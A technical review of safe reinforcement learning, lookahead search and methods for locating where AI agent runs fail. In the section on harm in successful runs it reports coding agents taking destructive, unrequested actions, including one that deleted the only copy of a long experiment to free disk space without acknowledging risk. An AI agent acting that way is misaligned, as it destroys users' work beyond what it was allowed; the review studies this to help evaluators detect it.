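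A critic that always warned would score perfectly on both measures, so the error in the predicted margin matters too. On flat ground in simulation, the mean squared error was 0.09 for λ-Reachability and 1.04 for the one-step update. With thrown balls, the errors were much closer, at 0.13 and 0.18.

Chen and colleagues attribute the late warnings of the one-step update to slow bootstrapping. That is plausible after only 2,000 training steps, but their comparison doesn't separate slow learning from the effect of the discount, because the $\lambda = 0$ version has both. The last column suggests that, with complete runs, a simpler method is to train the critic directly on the lowest margin that followed each state. Chen and colleagues treat this as an ideal reference because complete runs are often unavailable, and a recording that stops too early gives the wrong label.

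All of these scores describe one fixed walking policy, so a negative score indicates a state that this policy can't recover from, though another policy might. Shorter stretches sometimes worked better on the real robot. When the researchers pushed it, $\lambda = 0.5$ gave slightly earlier warnings than 0.99, possibly because noisy sensors made the distant future harder to predict.

### Keeping the sign correct

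The discounted score misjudges the corridor because it averages positive and negative margins. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid this by discounting each margin before choosing the lowest. For a task that requires avoiding failure, the equation becomes

$$V(s) = \min\left\{g(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(s')\right\}.$$

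Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so a dead end has a negative score at any discount. The update is still a contraction. In the corridor, the two scores compare as follows:

| Steps before failure | Fisac and colleagues, 0.9 | Fisac and colleagues, 0.99 | Sign-preserving, 0.9 | Sign-preserving, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | -0.18 | -0.90 | -0.59 | -0.95 |
| 20 | 0.76 | -0.64 | -0.12 | -0.82 |
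| 50 | 0.99 | -0.21 | -0.005 | -0.61 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.27 | -0.00003 | -0.37 |
| Patrol for ever | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sign is right in every row, but at a discount of 0.9 the entrance to a 50-state corridor differs from the safe patrol by only 0.005, which a small error in a neural network can erase. The patrol scores 0 because its discounted margin shrinks towards zero over time, so the score no longer shows how large a permanently safe state's margin is. A high discount is still necessary in practice, although the sign is correct without one when the values are exact.

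El-Hajj and colleagues tested their equation on two small systems with known dynamics: a point mass that had to reach a target, and a car with constant speed and limited steering that had to avoid a circular area. The learned scores closely matched grid solutions. Only the car test checks whether the sign is right, because the point mass can reach its target from anywhere given unlimited time. It is not known whether training with a neural network always converges, since fitting the network after each update can undo the contraction.

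### Combining the score with a task

An agent usually has a task as well as a safety requirement. A common approach limits the expected total cost of violations, but a policy can meet such a limit on average while individual runs fail. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, instead cap the task value at the safety score. Leaving out disturbances, their equation is

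$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, g\} + \gamma \min\left\{r + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],\ Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\right\},$$

where $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is the discounted safety score of the agent's current policy. A rich reward can't make up for a negative safety score, because the second minimum discards everything above it.

The cap must not interfere in safe states, so they multiply the margin by a large factor $K$. Their proof that the agent learns the best safe policy requires

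$$K \ge \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta_\Omega},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward and $\delta_\Omega$ is the lowest score that any safe policy has in the viability kernel. With a highest reward of 1, a discount of 0.99 and a lowest score of 0.1, the factor is 1,010. The researchers acknowledge that such large factors can make training unstable.

The proof also assumes that every action leading out of the kernel has a clearly negative safety score. The corridor can violate this assumption. At a discount of 0.99, the entrance to a 100-state corridor has a score of 0.27, and multiplying it by a large $K$ only raises the corridor's score.

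Rao and colleagues tested a neural version, JointSAC, in 11 simulated control tasks with an adversary that disturbed the robot. Over 1,500 test runs per task, its average violation cost rounded to 0.00 in seven tasks and was at most 0.03 in the others. A separate safety filter also had zero cost in seven tasks, but its highest task average was 0.35, and it earned less reward than JointSAC in ten of the 11. Eight of the tasks impose a speed limit, which a robot can often obey by slowing down, so they are a weak test of long dead ends.

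The score is also useful after an agent has entered a dead end, where every action has a failure probability of 1 and that probability can't be used to choose between them. In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) train a policy to maximise reward among safe actions while it is in the viability kernel, and to reduce the worst violation once it is outside. They use a diffusion model, which can represent separate groups of good actions. For instance, an agent may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, while the average of the two actions leads straight into it. In quadrotor and aircraft simulations, their method had the best or nearly the best task performance and seldom mistook unsafe states for safe ones. The recovery part reduces the predicted damage but can't guarantee an escape.

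### Working back from a known end

A fixed time limit removes the need for a discount, because the score at the last step is the margin there. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, start at that step and train backwards in short windows. They freeze each window's trained networks and use them as the starting point for the window before it. Errors can still pass from one window to the next, so the method also corrects each window with simulated runs and gives extra weight to states that the critic wrongly rated as safe.

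Other neural methods require a precise estimate of how the score changes with the state, which is hard to learn. Feng and colleagues avoid this for systems in which controls and disturbances have a linear effect. The best action then usually sets each control to its upper or lower limit, so the program simulates both limits and compares the resulting scores. With four controls and three disturbances, this takes 14 evaluations per state. They applied the method to problems with up to 80 dimensions and to model racing cars with more than 16,000 sensor inputs. The resulting safety filter worked on new tracks and on a physical car without further training. However, the score still misses failures beyond the time limit. With a limit of 40 steps, for example, the entrance to a 50-state corridor has a perfect score of 1.

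Safe-arrival values need no early sign in the margin, because they ask whether the agent can reach a place known to be safe. The value described earlier, $\gamma^N$ for a safe arrival after $N$ steps and zero otherwise, is zero throughout the corridor. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses it to train a backup policy that steers a robot into a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. At each decision, a program simulates the backup policy for a fixed time $T$ and calculates

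$$\min\left\{\min_{0 \le t \le T} g_{\text{safe}}(x_t),\ g_{\text{base}}(x_T)\right\}.$$

The first part is the lowest safety margin on the simulated path, and the second shows whether the path ends in the safe region. The program then changes the task policy's action as little as possible while keeping a safe escape path available. The backup policy doesn't have to be proven safe, because the simulation checks each path. In tests on lane-keeping and a 10-dimensional quadrotor flying loops, the method stayed safe in every case. It requires known, deterministic dynamics, and it rejects safe states from which the backup policy needs longer than $T$ to reach the safe region.

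### Margins, disturbances and guarantees

A useful margin has to cover every way of failing. A car can swerve clear of an obstacle and then spin out of control, so *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the distance between the vehicles with a measure of the car's stability. The method divides each by a typical size, so that neither dominates merely because of its units, and then uses a smooth version of the lower margin, which errs slightly on the side of caution. The researchers learned the score from recordings of extreme driving. In simulated and real tests on slippery roads, their method reached the goal more often and kept larger margins than the methods they compared it with.

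Many tasks have no natural margin. A Sokoban level is either solvable or not, and the number of boxes still to be delivered doesn't show which. A designer can always set the margin to 1 for "not failed" and -1 for "failed". But with random outcomes, the expected lowest margin is then $1 - 2p$, where $p$ is the probability of failure, so the score provides no information beyond that probability.

Many reachability methods also assume the worst possible disturbance. Suppose a wet road can reduce the car's braking from 5 to 3 m/s². From 20 m/s, the worst-case stopping distance is then 67 metres instead of 40. With a wall 50 metres ahead, the method gives the car's state a negative score, although on a dry road the car would stop with 10 metres to spare. A negative score therefore means that no policy can guarantee safety, which is a weaker claim than that every policy will fail. The method rules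 out more usable states as the range of possible disturbances widens.

The strict guarantees hold for exact scores, which a grid can approximate closely only in a few dimensions. Rao and colleagues state that neural approximation breaks their guarantee, and they also assume the agent observes the full state. Li and colleagues likewise judge the safety of their trained policies by experiment. States with learned scores just above zero deserve the most testing, because a small error there can make a dead end look safe.

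## Looking ahead far enough to see the failure

A learned score judges a state without working out what follows from it. An agent with a model of its environment can also simulate the next steps, which is called lookahead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that agents built on language models usually don't do this. They treat step-by-step reasoning as a step-wise greedy policy, which takes whichever action has the highest score at the current step:

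$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_a \hat r(s, a, T(s,a)).$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the next state and $\hat r$ is an immediate score, such as how relevant the step looks to the question. The analysis covers deterministic tasks in which the agent has full information, so failures can't be due to chance or hidden facts.

### What one step of lookahead can fix

The paper proves three propositions, each with a small constructed example.

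- A greedy policy can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose neither of two actions earns anything immediately, but the one with the lower score leads to a reward of $M$ at the next step. The greedy agent takes the other action and earns nothing, however large $M$ is.
- Beam search doesn't cure this. It keeps the $B$ partial paths with the highest total scores so far instead of only one. With a beam of 8, nine useless first actions that each score 1 are enough to push out a good first action that scores 0. A similar example exists for any width.
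- One step of lookahead is enough in some environments. In the first example, an agent that adds the next step's reward to each action's total compares $M$ with 0 and chooses correctly.

"One step" in the third proof means two rewards, the action's own and the following one. An appendix to the paper uses $k$ for the number of rewards in view, so the same example needs $k = 2$ there. It also shows that for a task of $H$ steps with rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, an agent that sees $k$ rewards ahead can lose at least

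$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor.$$

In a 41-step task, that amounts to eight full rewards for $k = 4$ and four for $k = 9$. In the proof, each reward is one step beyond the agent's view.

These results depend on what the score measures. Wang and colleagues do not assume that the score is a true value, and in their proofs it is unrelated to later rewards. If it were the exact optimal action value, taking the highest-scoring action at every step would be optimal and search would be unnecessary. The propositions therefore show that the danger comes from relying on local scores rather than from choosing one action at a time.

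### Walking through a graph of facts

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues had agents answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which an action might lead from a film to its director. Every graph contained a path to the answer. The questions came from three datasets. WebQSP questions mostly need one or two steps, CWQ questions typically need two to four, and GrailQA questions involve more complex combinations.

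The paper compares a greedy agent, a beam search of width 8, a two-step lookahead and its own method, FLARE. At each decision, FLARE has a language model propose up to eight actions and runs 16 simulations of at most three steps. The model then scores whole simulated paths by comparing them with one another, and each action's value is the average score of the paths through it. The agent takes the highest-valued first action and plans again from the new state.

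| Strategy | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Trap as first action | First error (step) | Right answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The first three columns give accuracy, averaged over four language models and two agent frameworks. LLaMA 8B, the smallest model, did better with FLARE than a greedy GPT-4o in five of six comparisons and was 0.1 points behind in the sixth.

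A trap here is a first action with a high immediate score that either makes the answer unreachable or leads to a much longer route. Beam search chose traps more often than the greedy agent did because it ranks paths by summing the same misleading scores. It was still more accurate than the greedy agent, so keeping several paths open had some benefit later.

The researchers tested how much the first decision matters by fixing each strategy's first action. All the strategies performed about equally well when they had to start with a correct action, and all failed when they had to start with a trap. The paper gives no figures for this test. The paths were only one to four steps long, so the first action was a large part of the task, and the result may not carry over to runs of hundreds of steps.

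Some of the traps leave a longer route to the answer, so they are not dead ends. If all the strategies fail after such a step, the agents have failed even though a route remained. The errors in the last column of the table may also leave a route to the answer, since any departure from an optimal path counts as an error. Each strategy also made different errors, so part of the difference in recovery may come from how serious those errors were.

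FLARE also helped in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation in which plausible actions can lead to dead ends. The agent completed 77.8% of 200 tasks with FLARE, compared with 61.3% with ReAct, a common step-by-step framework. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4%, less than one task below the FLARE result. Training can therefore make a policy account for some long-term consequences without running an explicit search.

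In a sample of 50 failed runs per method and dataset, the greedy and beam-search agents failed mostly because of bad early choices. With FLARE, a larger share of failures came from going in circles or stopping too soon. Going in circles is a policy-specific trap, which looking three steps ahead may not reveal.

### The corridor again

A short lookahead suits the graph questions because three steps cover most of the route. The guard robot's corridor is harder because the failure comes much later. Starting from the patrol, the robot takes 20 steps to walk through a 20-state corridor and fails on the 21st. Without discounting, the shortcut's apparent advantage grows from 1 to 20 as the search gets deeper, and the search must reach 21 steps to include the penalty.

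Replanning after every step doesn't help, because a robot that looks ten steps ahead doesn't see the failure until it reaches the eleventh corridor state, when it can no longer turn back.

Search time grows quickly with depth. With four actions per step, there are $4^{20}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$, sequences of 20 actions, and checking them all at a million per second would take almost 13 days. But many sequences lead to the same state, so a program that records the states it has visited needs to examine each one only once. On an open six-by-six Sokoban floor, four boxes and a keeper have only about 1.9 million arrangements, so exhaustive search is practical and can prove that a board is unsolvable.

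Alternatively, the agent can stop the simulation early and estimate what lies beyond the last simulated state, called a leaf. If a reliable dead-end estimate gives the first corridor state a failure probability of 1, one simulated step is enough to reject the shortcut. An estimate that is accurate only near the failure still reduces the required search depth. If it is accurate for the last eight corridor states, the robot has to search 13 steps instead of 21.

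### What sampling can miss

Monte Carlo tree search avoids checking every sequence by spending most of its simulations on promising branches. Its best-known version, UCT, repeatedly walks down the tree of possible actions and chooses the branch $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar X_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_p}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar X_i$ is the average result of the simulations through that branch so far, $n_i$ is their number, and $n_p$ is the number of visits to the state above. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets its weight. When the walk reaches a new state, the program estimates its value, often by playing random moves to the end, and includes the result in the averages along the path.

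If simulations run to the actual end of the episode, every simulation from a true dead end fails, so the average shows the failure. But averaging can obscure the danger when only a few continuations fail, which matters if an opponent or chance can select one of them. Suppose a chess move allows 30 replies, one of which wins immediately for the opponent, while random play after each of the others gives the player a 60% chance of winning. One simulation per reply gives an average of about 58%, although a competent opponent will always win. Minimax search assumes the opponent will choose the best reply, so it values the move at zero.

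Simulations can also miss a failure by chance. If an action leads to disaster 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 independent simulations will show it.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call a position a shallow trap if the opponent can force a win from it within a few moves. They found that such traps are surprisingly common in chess, even in grandmaster games, but unlikely in Go. Minimax search could find the traps, but UCT failed to identify them and spent much of its time on far deeper lines.

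In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman also looked for "soft traps", positions where a mistake loses a significant advantage but not necessarily the game. They found at least one in 52% of 50 grandmaster games, based on large disagreements between two-level and eight-level minimax searches. With a good chess evaluation and 50,000 simulations per move, UCT was only about as strong as a two-level minimax search. Without any chess knowledge, UCT clearly beat minimax when both examined about the same number of positions. The weakness therefore depends on the game and the available estimates, and it isn't a reason to reject sampling everywhere.

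### When the only good path looks bad

Averages can also make a search miss an escape. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree in which the agent can leave or continue at each of $D$ levels. With $D = 10$, leaving immediately earns 0.9, leaving one level later earns 0.8, and so on down to 0. Only an agent that continues all ten times earns 1. Until the search finds the reward of 1, each deeper simulation makes continuing look worse.

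UCT will find the best path eventually, but it can take an absurdly long time. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended it to the search rule of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. For that rule with no preference between the two actions, the number of simulations is at least

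$$2^{2^{\lfloor D - 1 - 2\log_2(cD) \rfloor}},$$

where $c$ is again the weight on exploration. For $D = 20$ and $c = 2$, this is $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, while a complete binary tree of that depth has only about a million leaves. The paper's own figure for this example is above $10^{200}$, apparently because the calculation used natural logarithms instead of base 2. The same slip affects its example for an older variant of UCT at depth 25, where the formula guarantees only 65,536 simulations instead of more than $10^{100}$. The conclusion still holds for deeper trees, since the bound grows double-exponentially.

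A planner may mistake a difficult but solvable state for a dead end, or take a comfortable exit that rules out success. In a deterministic task, a simple remedy can be to never visit the same final state twice. Orseau and Munos point out that their bound doesn't apply to a program that does this. In this tree, which has $D+1$ endings, such a program needs at most 21 simulations for $D = 20$. If each exit leads to a large subtree instead, the program has many more endings to rule out.

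Coquelin and Munos also proposed a version of UCT that explores more near the root. It avoids the worst delays, but it keeps sampling both branches almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even if one contains only zeros and the other only ones. Later methods can handle such trees too, including the planner tested on them in *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues, 2021). However, success on a deceptive tree is weak evidence of success on other tasks. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) warns of this in its own comparison with Monte Carlo tree search, particularly for tasks with opponents or random outcomes.

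### More search, worse choices

A larger search budget can make decisions worse, a problem called lookahead pathology. Researchers first found it in minimax search in the 1980s and later in single-agent tasks. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) showed that it can also affect UCT.

They generated artificial two-player games in which every position is either won or lost. When the player to move can win, one move always preserves the win, and each other move loses it with probability $\gamma$, the critical rate. At $\gamma = 0$ no move loses the win, and at $\gamma = 1$ every move but one does. For each setting, they ran UCT on 500 games with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations.

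At $\gamma = 1$, UCT's first move became less accurate with more search, whatever the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and a strong preference for exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax search had the same problem, especially at critical rates of 0.7 or more.

The cause is again averaging. With two moves per position and $\gamma = 1$, the share of won positions deep in the tree alternates from level to level between about two thirds and one third, whether the first move was right or wrong. A search that spreads widely over those levels gets nearly the same average for both moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this can happen even if the program knows the true value of every position it visits. Their proof requires an exploration constant of at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\ln N)}$ for $N$ simulations, which is about 330 for $N =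 100$ and far above normal settings. In their experiments, however, the effect appeared at much lower constants.

Real tasks can have high critical rates. In about 40–50% of the chess positions sampled, a strong chess program judged that more than 90% of the alternative moves changed the outcome. The paper does not show that UCT gets worse with more search in chess itself, and it leaves real domains to future work.

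Errors in the leaf estimate can cause a related problem for a single agent. Suppose the estimate wrongly rates 1% of dead ends as safe. A one-step check of a lost Sokoban board is then wrong 1% of the time. But suppose a deeper search reaches 1,000 other positions from that board and picks the one that looks best. If the errors are independent, the search is almost certain to find at least one dead end rated as safe, and the lost board will look solvable.

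Because no state after a dead end is solvable, the search can reject a path if the estimate flags any state along it. This catches more false passes, but false alarms also accumulate. If the estimate flags 1% of safe states and its errors are independent, the search has about an 18% chance of rejecting a safe path of 20 states.

### Plans inside a network without a planner

An agent without an explicit search procedure isn't necessarily greedy. Bush and colleagues studied a Sokoban agent that learned from reward alone, with no built-in model of the game and no search algorithm. Its network runs three rounds of computation before each move and, because it is recurrent, can keep and revise information from one round to the next.

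The researchers trained linear probes to read two predictions from the network's activations for every square of the board: the direction from which the keeper will next step onto it, and the direction in which the keeper will next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the activations than with the raw board. Together, the predictions form a plan whose routes usually connect the keeper to the boxes and the boxes to their targets.

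The network develops these plans in a way that resembles a search, extending several routes at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some examples, it starts with an obvious route that turns out to be impossible and replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, its plans became more accurate over those rounds. During training, readable plans emerged at about the same time as the agent became able to solve more levels with extra thinking time.

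To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed the activations so that the agent would take a longer route than it normally chose. They tested each kind of change on 200 specially designed levels. Redirecting the keeper worked in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28–34% for random changes of similar size. Redirecting a box worked in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32% for random changes.

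So a policy that outputs one action at a time can still take distant consequences into account, and step-by-step reasoning isn't always greedy. But the agent's plans often contain gaps, and it can't solve some levels. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans also comes mainly from individual examples. An easy first experiment when testing an agent is to give it extra thinking time. If this prevents a fatal push, the agent had the necessary knowledge but too little computation.

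### Choosing how to search

The required depth depends on how long after the fatal decision the search can first detect the failure, either from the penalty itself or from a warning in the leaf estimate. The most direct way to check the depth is to collect states just before known dead ends and measure how often the agent chooses a safe action at different search budgets. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting accuracy against search effort before relying on UCT. The plot should extend to large budgets, because in the corridor the search is still wrong at 20 steps and becomes right only at 21.

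With a fixed amount of computation, considering more actions at each step means searching fewer steps ahead. A million action sequences cover about ten steps with four actions each, or 20 steps with two. FLARE reduced computation by limiting the search to actions proposed by the language model. With LLaMA 8B, the full method reached 74.9% accuracy using 21,000 tokens, while the version without this limit needed 61,000 tokens for similar accuracy. However, the proposals may leave out the only safe action. If they include it 95% of the time at each step, a safe route that needs 20 such steps will be included in only 36% of searches.

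A leaf estimate should measure the chance of failure or the long-term value, because another local score can miss failures that lie beyond the search depth. It also needs testing on states that the search selects, because the search can keep reaching the rare states where the estimate is wrong, even if its average accuracy on recorded runs is good.

Looking further ahead helps only as far as the model is accurate. The graph experiments used the true transitions, but most agents have to predict them. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time predicts a whole 20-step path correctly only 67% of the time. Errors that predict an escape where none exists are especially harmful, because the planner searches for the best path and will tend to choose one with such an error. If the agent can undo its actions, it can check the model's prediction in the real environment before going further.

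The last choice is how many actions to carry out before looking again. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sokoban agent that commits to four moves at once, miscounts the pushes and drives a box into a corner on the third. The paper's method learns to choose between one, two, four and eight actions at each decision, within a limit on the number of decisions per run. It solved 35.9% of Sokoban levels, compared with 32.8% for the best fixed number of actions. The gain was much larger on a sliding puzzle, from 45.3% to 60.9%, even though every move there is reversible, so avoiding irreversible mistakes can't be the main reason for the improvement.

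The best fixed number of moves per decision in Sokoban was eight, the largest available, probably because the agent had only six decisions per level. An agent that looked after every move could make only six moves. Li and colleagues also let general-purpose models choose the number themselves, with mixed results. GPT-5.6-Terra solved 57.8% of Sokoban levels this way, compared with 43.8% using the best fixed number tested, but on short science tasks it succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 58.2%.

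The agent can replan after every action if making a new observation takes few resources. Otherwise, it can carry out a series of reversible moves together and observe just before an irreversible one, because observing after a fatal push is too late to prevent the failure.

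## Finding the point of no return in an agent's run

Lookahead can prevent a fatal step, but once a run has failed, the task is to find the step after which the agent could no longer succeed. The first visible sign of trouble, such as a failing test, may come much later. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) look for this step by restarting a coding agent from different points in its own failed run and counting how often it succeeds.

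### Resuming an agent partway through

The quantity they estimate is the prefix value,

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t,\ \pi,\ B - t \text{ steps left}],$$

where $h_t$ is the task plus every action and observation up to step $t$, $\pi$ is the agent and $B$ is its step limit. At the start of a run, this is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task. At the end of a failed run it is zero. The same measurement served earlier to check critics of mathematical text, but a coding agent also changes files, so the experimenter has to rebuild its environment as well as its history.

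The method has five stages:

1. Replay the run. A program starts a fresh copy of the environment, repeats the recorded commands and compares every output and changed file with the recording. If anything differs, apart from harmless values such as timestamps, Shen and colleagues discard the run.
2. Screen it. The agent resumes eight times from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that, and from just before the end. It receives the recorded history, a new random seed and the remaining budget, and the task's own tests decide whether it succeeds.
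3. Narrow down the drop. If the success rate falls by at least 0.25 between two neighbouring points, the program tests the midpoint and continues with the half that has the larger drop, until only one step is left.
4. Confirm it with 32 continuations on each side.
5. Certify the point of no return. The program takes the first screened point without a success and raises its continuations to 24. If the point passes the test below, the program searches backwards for the earliest step that also passes.

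The test uses a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the prefix value, which must be below 0.15. With no successes in $K$ continuations, the bound is

$$\frac{z^2}{K + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.645,$$

or 0.10 for $K = 24$. A single success in 24 raises it to about 0.17 by the same method (the paper gives 0.19), and the step fails the test. A certified point of no return therefore means that this agent, with this budget, very probably has less than a 15% chance. It doesn't prove that the state is a dead end.

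Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step. They also smooth the curve so that it never rises, then divide its largest drop by the sum of all its drops. If the result is at least 0.5, they call the failure a cliff. Otherwise, they call it an erosion, in which the agent's chance of success falls gradually.

### A small invented curve

Suppose an agent with a limit of 60 steps submits a wrong solution after 40. All the numbers in this example are invented.

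| Resumed after step | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 19 of 32 | 0.59 |
| 13 | 4 of 32 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 1 of 8 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1 of 8 | 0.13 |
| 22 | 1 of 8 | 0.13 |
| 23 | 0 of 24 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 of 24 | 0 |
| 39 | 0 of 8 | 0 |

To keep the table short, the screening covered only steps 0, 10, 20, 30 and 39, and found a fall between steps 10 and 20. Testing steps 15, 12 and 13 in turn traced the fall to step 13, and further continuations confirmed a drop of 0.47. To find the point of no return, the program certified step 30, then worked backwards, trying steps 25 and 22 before settling on step 23. The whole curve took 168 continuations.

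The largest drop accounts for $0.47/0.63$, or 75%, of the loss, so this failure is a cliff. If the agent had lost the same amount in five equal drops, the share would be 20% and the failure would be an erosion. Between steps 13 and 22, the agent's chance of success is much lower than at the start, but still about one in eight.

### Where the coding agents lost their runs

Shen and colleagues used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software. Their main agent, built on the model Qwen3.6-27B, attempted each task eight times. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28, and only 21 tasks had between two and six successes. The failed runs they studied came from these 21, because a run on a hopeless task has no chance of success to lose, and failures on an easy task are rare accidents.

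The researchers built curves for 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 continuations per run. They classed 17 failures as cliffs and 30 as erosions. The decisive step typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first code edit. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step.

In one run, the agent had to fix a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. After step 5, it succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. At step 6, it decided that the fault was in a different class and searched for that class's file. After that step, it succeeded in none of 32 continuations. The drop came from the wrong diagnosis, which the agent then followed, not from the harmless search command.

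The method locates a decisive step only roughly. When Shen and colleagues simulated it on their measured curves, it found the exact step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Leaving out the confirmation stage cut the computation by about half but lowered the exact rate to 16%. *PIVOT* (2026) reports similar imprecision with travel-planning agents. A probe that resumed the agent only once per step came within one step of the majority verdict in 63% of cases.

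Shen and colleagues consider the certified point of no return more reliable, but their table shows that in four of the 47 runs the largest drop comes after that point. One of these runs has its point of no return at step 76, yet its fitted curve falls by about 0.21 at step 98. In two others the point of no return is the start of the run, although the agent had solved each task at least twice in eight attempts.

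A likely reason is that the definition requires the value to stay low at every later step, while the schedule guarantees 24 continuations only at the candidate step. Later steps may get only eight, and even if all eight fail, the upper bound on the value is still 0.25. Anyone relying on a certified point should test some later steps as thoroughly as the candidate.

The step limit also affects the result. For the main agent, 31% of continuations ran out of steps. A weaker agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, produced similar curves for 60 failed runs (20 cliffs and 40 erosions), but 58% of its continuations ran out of steps. When the researchers restored the full step budget in ten of its runs, the decisive step moved later in all ten. Part of the measured loss therefore came from running out of steps, which a higher limit could fix.

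### Finding the first mistake by reading

The usual way to locate a failure is to read the record of a run and mark the first mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,518 runs: 1,851 computer tasks in a terminal, 565 software repairs and 102 scientific data analyses. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A decision counted as an error only if it changed the state of the task, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from a solution.

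The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake. The rate was 72% for software repair and 19% for terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since failing tests often reveal coding mistakes that the agent has overlooked. The first mistake is therefore a poor substitute for the point of no return, particularly in software.

The annotators found no single decisive error in 588 runs, or 43% of those that failed. In more than 80% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so judging that step alone would not have revealed the failure.

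Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of the runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six large language models to find the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the exact step most often on software repair (26.8%), and GPT-5.5 did so on terminal tasks (32.3%). GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the human label about half the time. The models also had trouble detecting whether a software run contained a mistake at all. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%, but about two in five of the runs GPT-5.5 flagged had no mistake.

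The researchers then trained Scout, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, to label every step. It learned first from worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. Most steps are correct, so a model can score well by never reporting an error. In a 30-step run with three errors, labelling every step as correct gives 100% accuracy on the correct steps and 0% on the errors, for an average of 50%. Scout's reward multiplies the two accuracies instead, giving zero, and adds a smaller reward for correctly judging whether the run contains any error.

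Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the large models. They also used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, barely more than Gemini 3 Flash's 77.4%. Scout chose by estimating the probability that each attempt was correct as a whole, so the gains aren't evidence that knowing where a run went wrong helps.

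### Harm in successful runs

Reading a run can also reveal damage that the task's tests miss. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment.

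Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two language models judged the actions. That is at most about 1.2% of all solved runs. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so finding them required reading the whole run.

A prefix value based on the task's tests would not fall when the agent deleted the experiment, because the agent could still pass the tests. The evaluator can detect such a loss only if its objective counts the deletion as a failure.

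### When labels and prefix values disagree

Shen and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving the TRAVERSE instructions to four language models and measuring the prefix value just before and after each step the models marked. The models gave 188 answers on the main agent's 47 failed runs, marking a step in 162 and answering "no mistake" in 26. At 66% of the marked steps, the measured success rate did not drop. Only 7 of the 188 answers identified the decisive step.

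In the Matplotlib run, three of the models marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth marked step 49, where a test passed, but the agent had lost its chance of success long before then.

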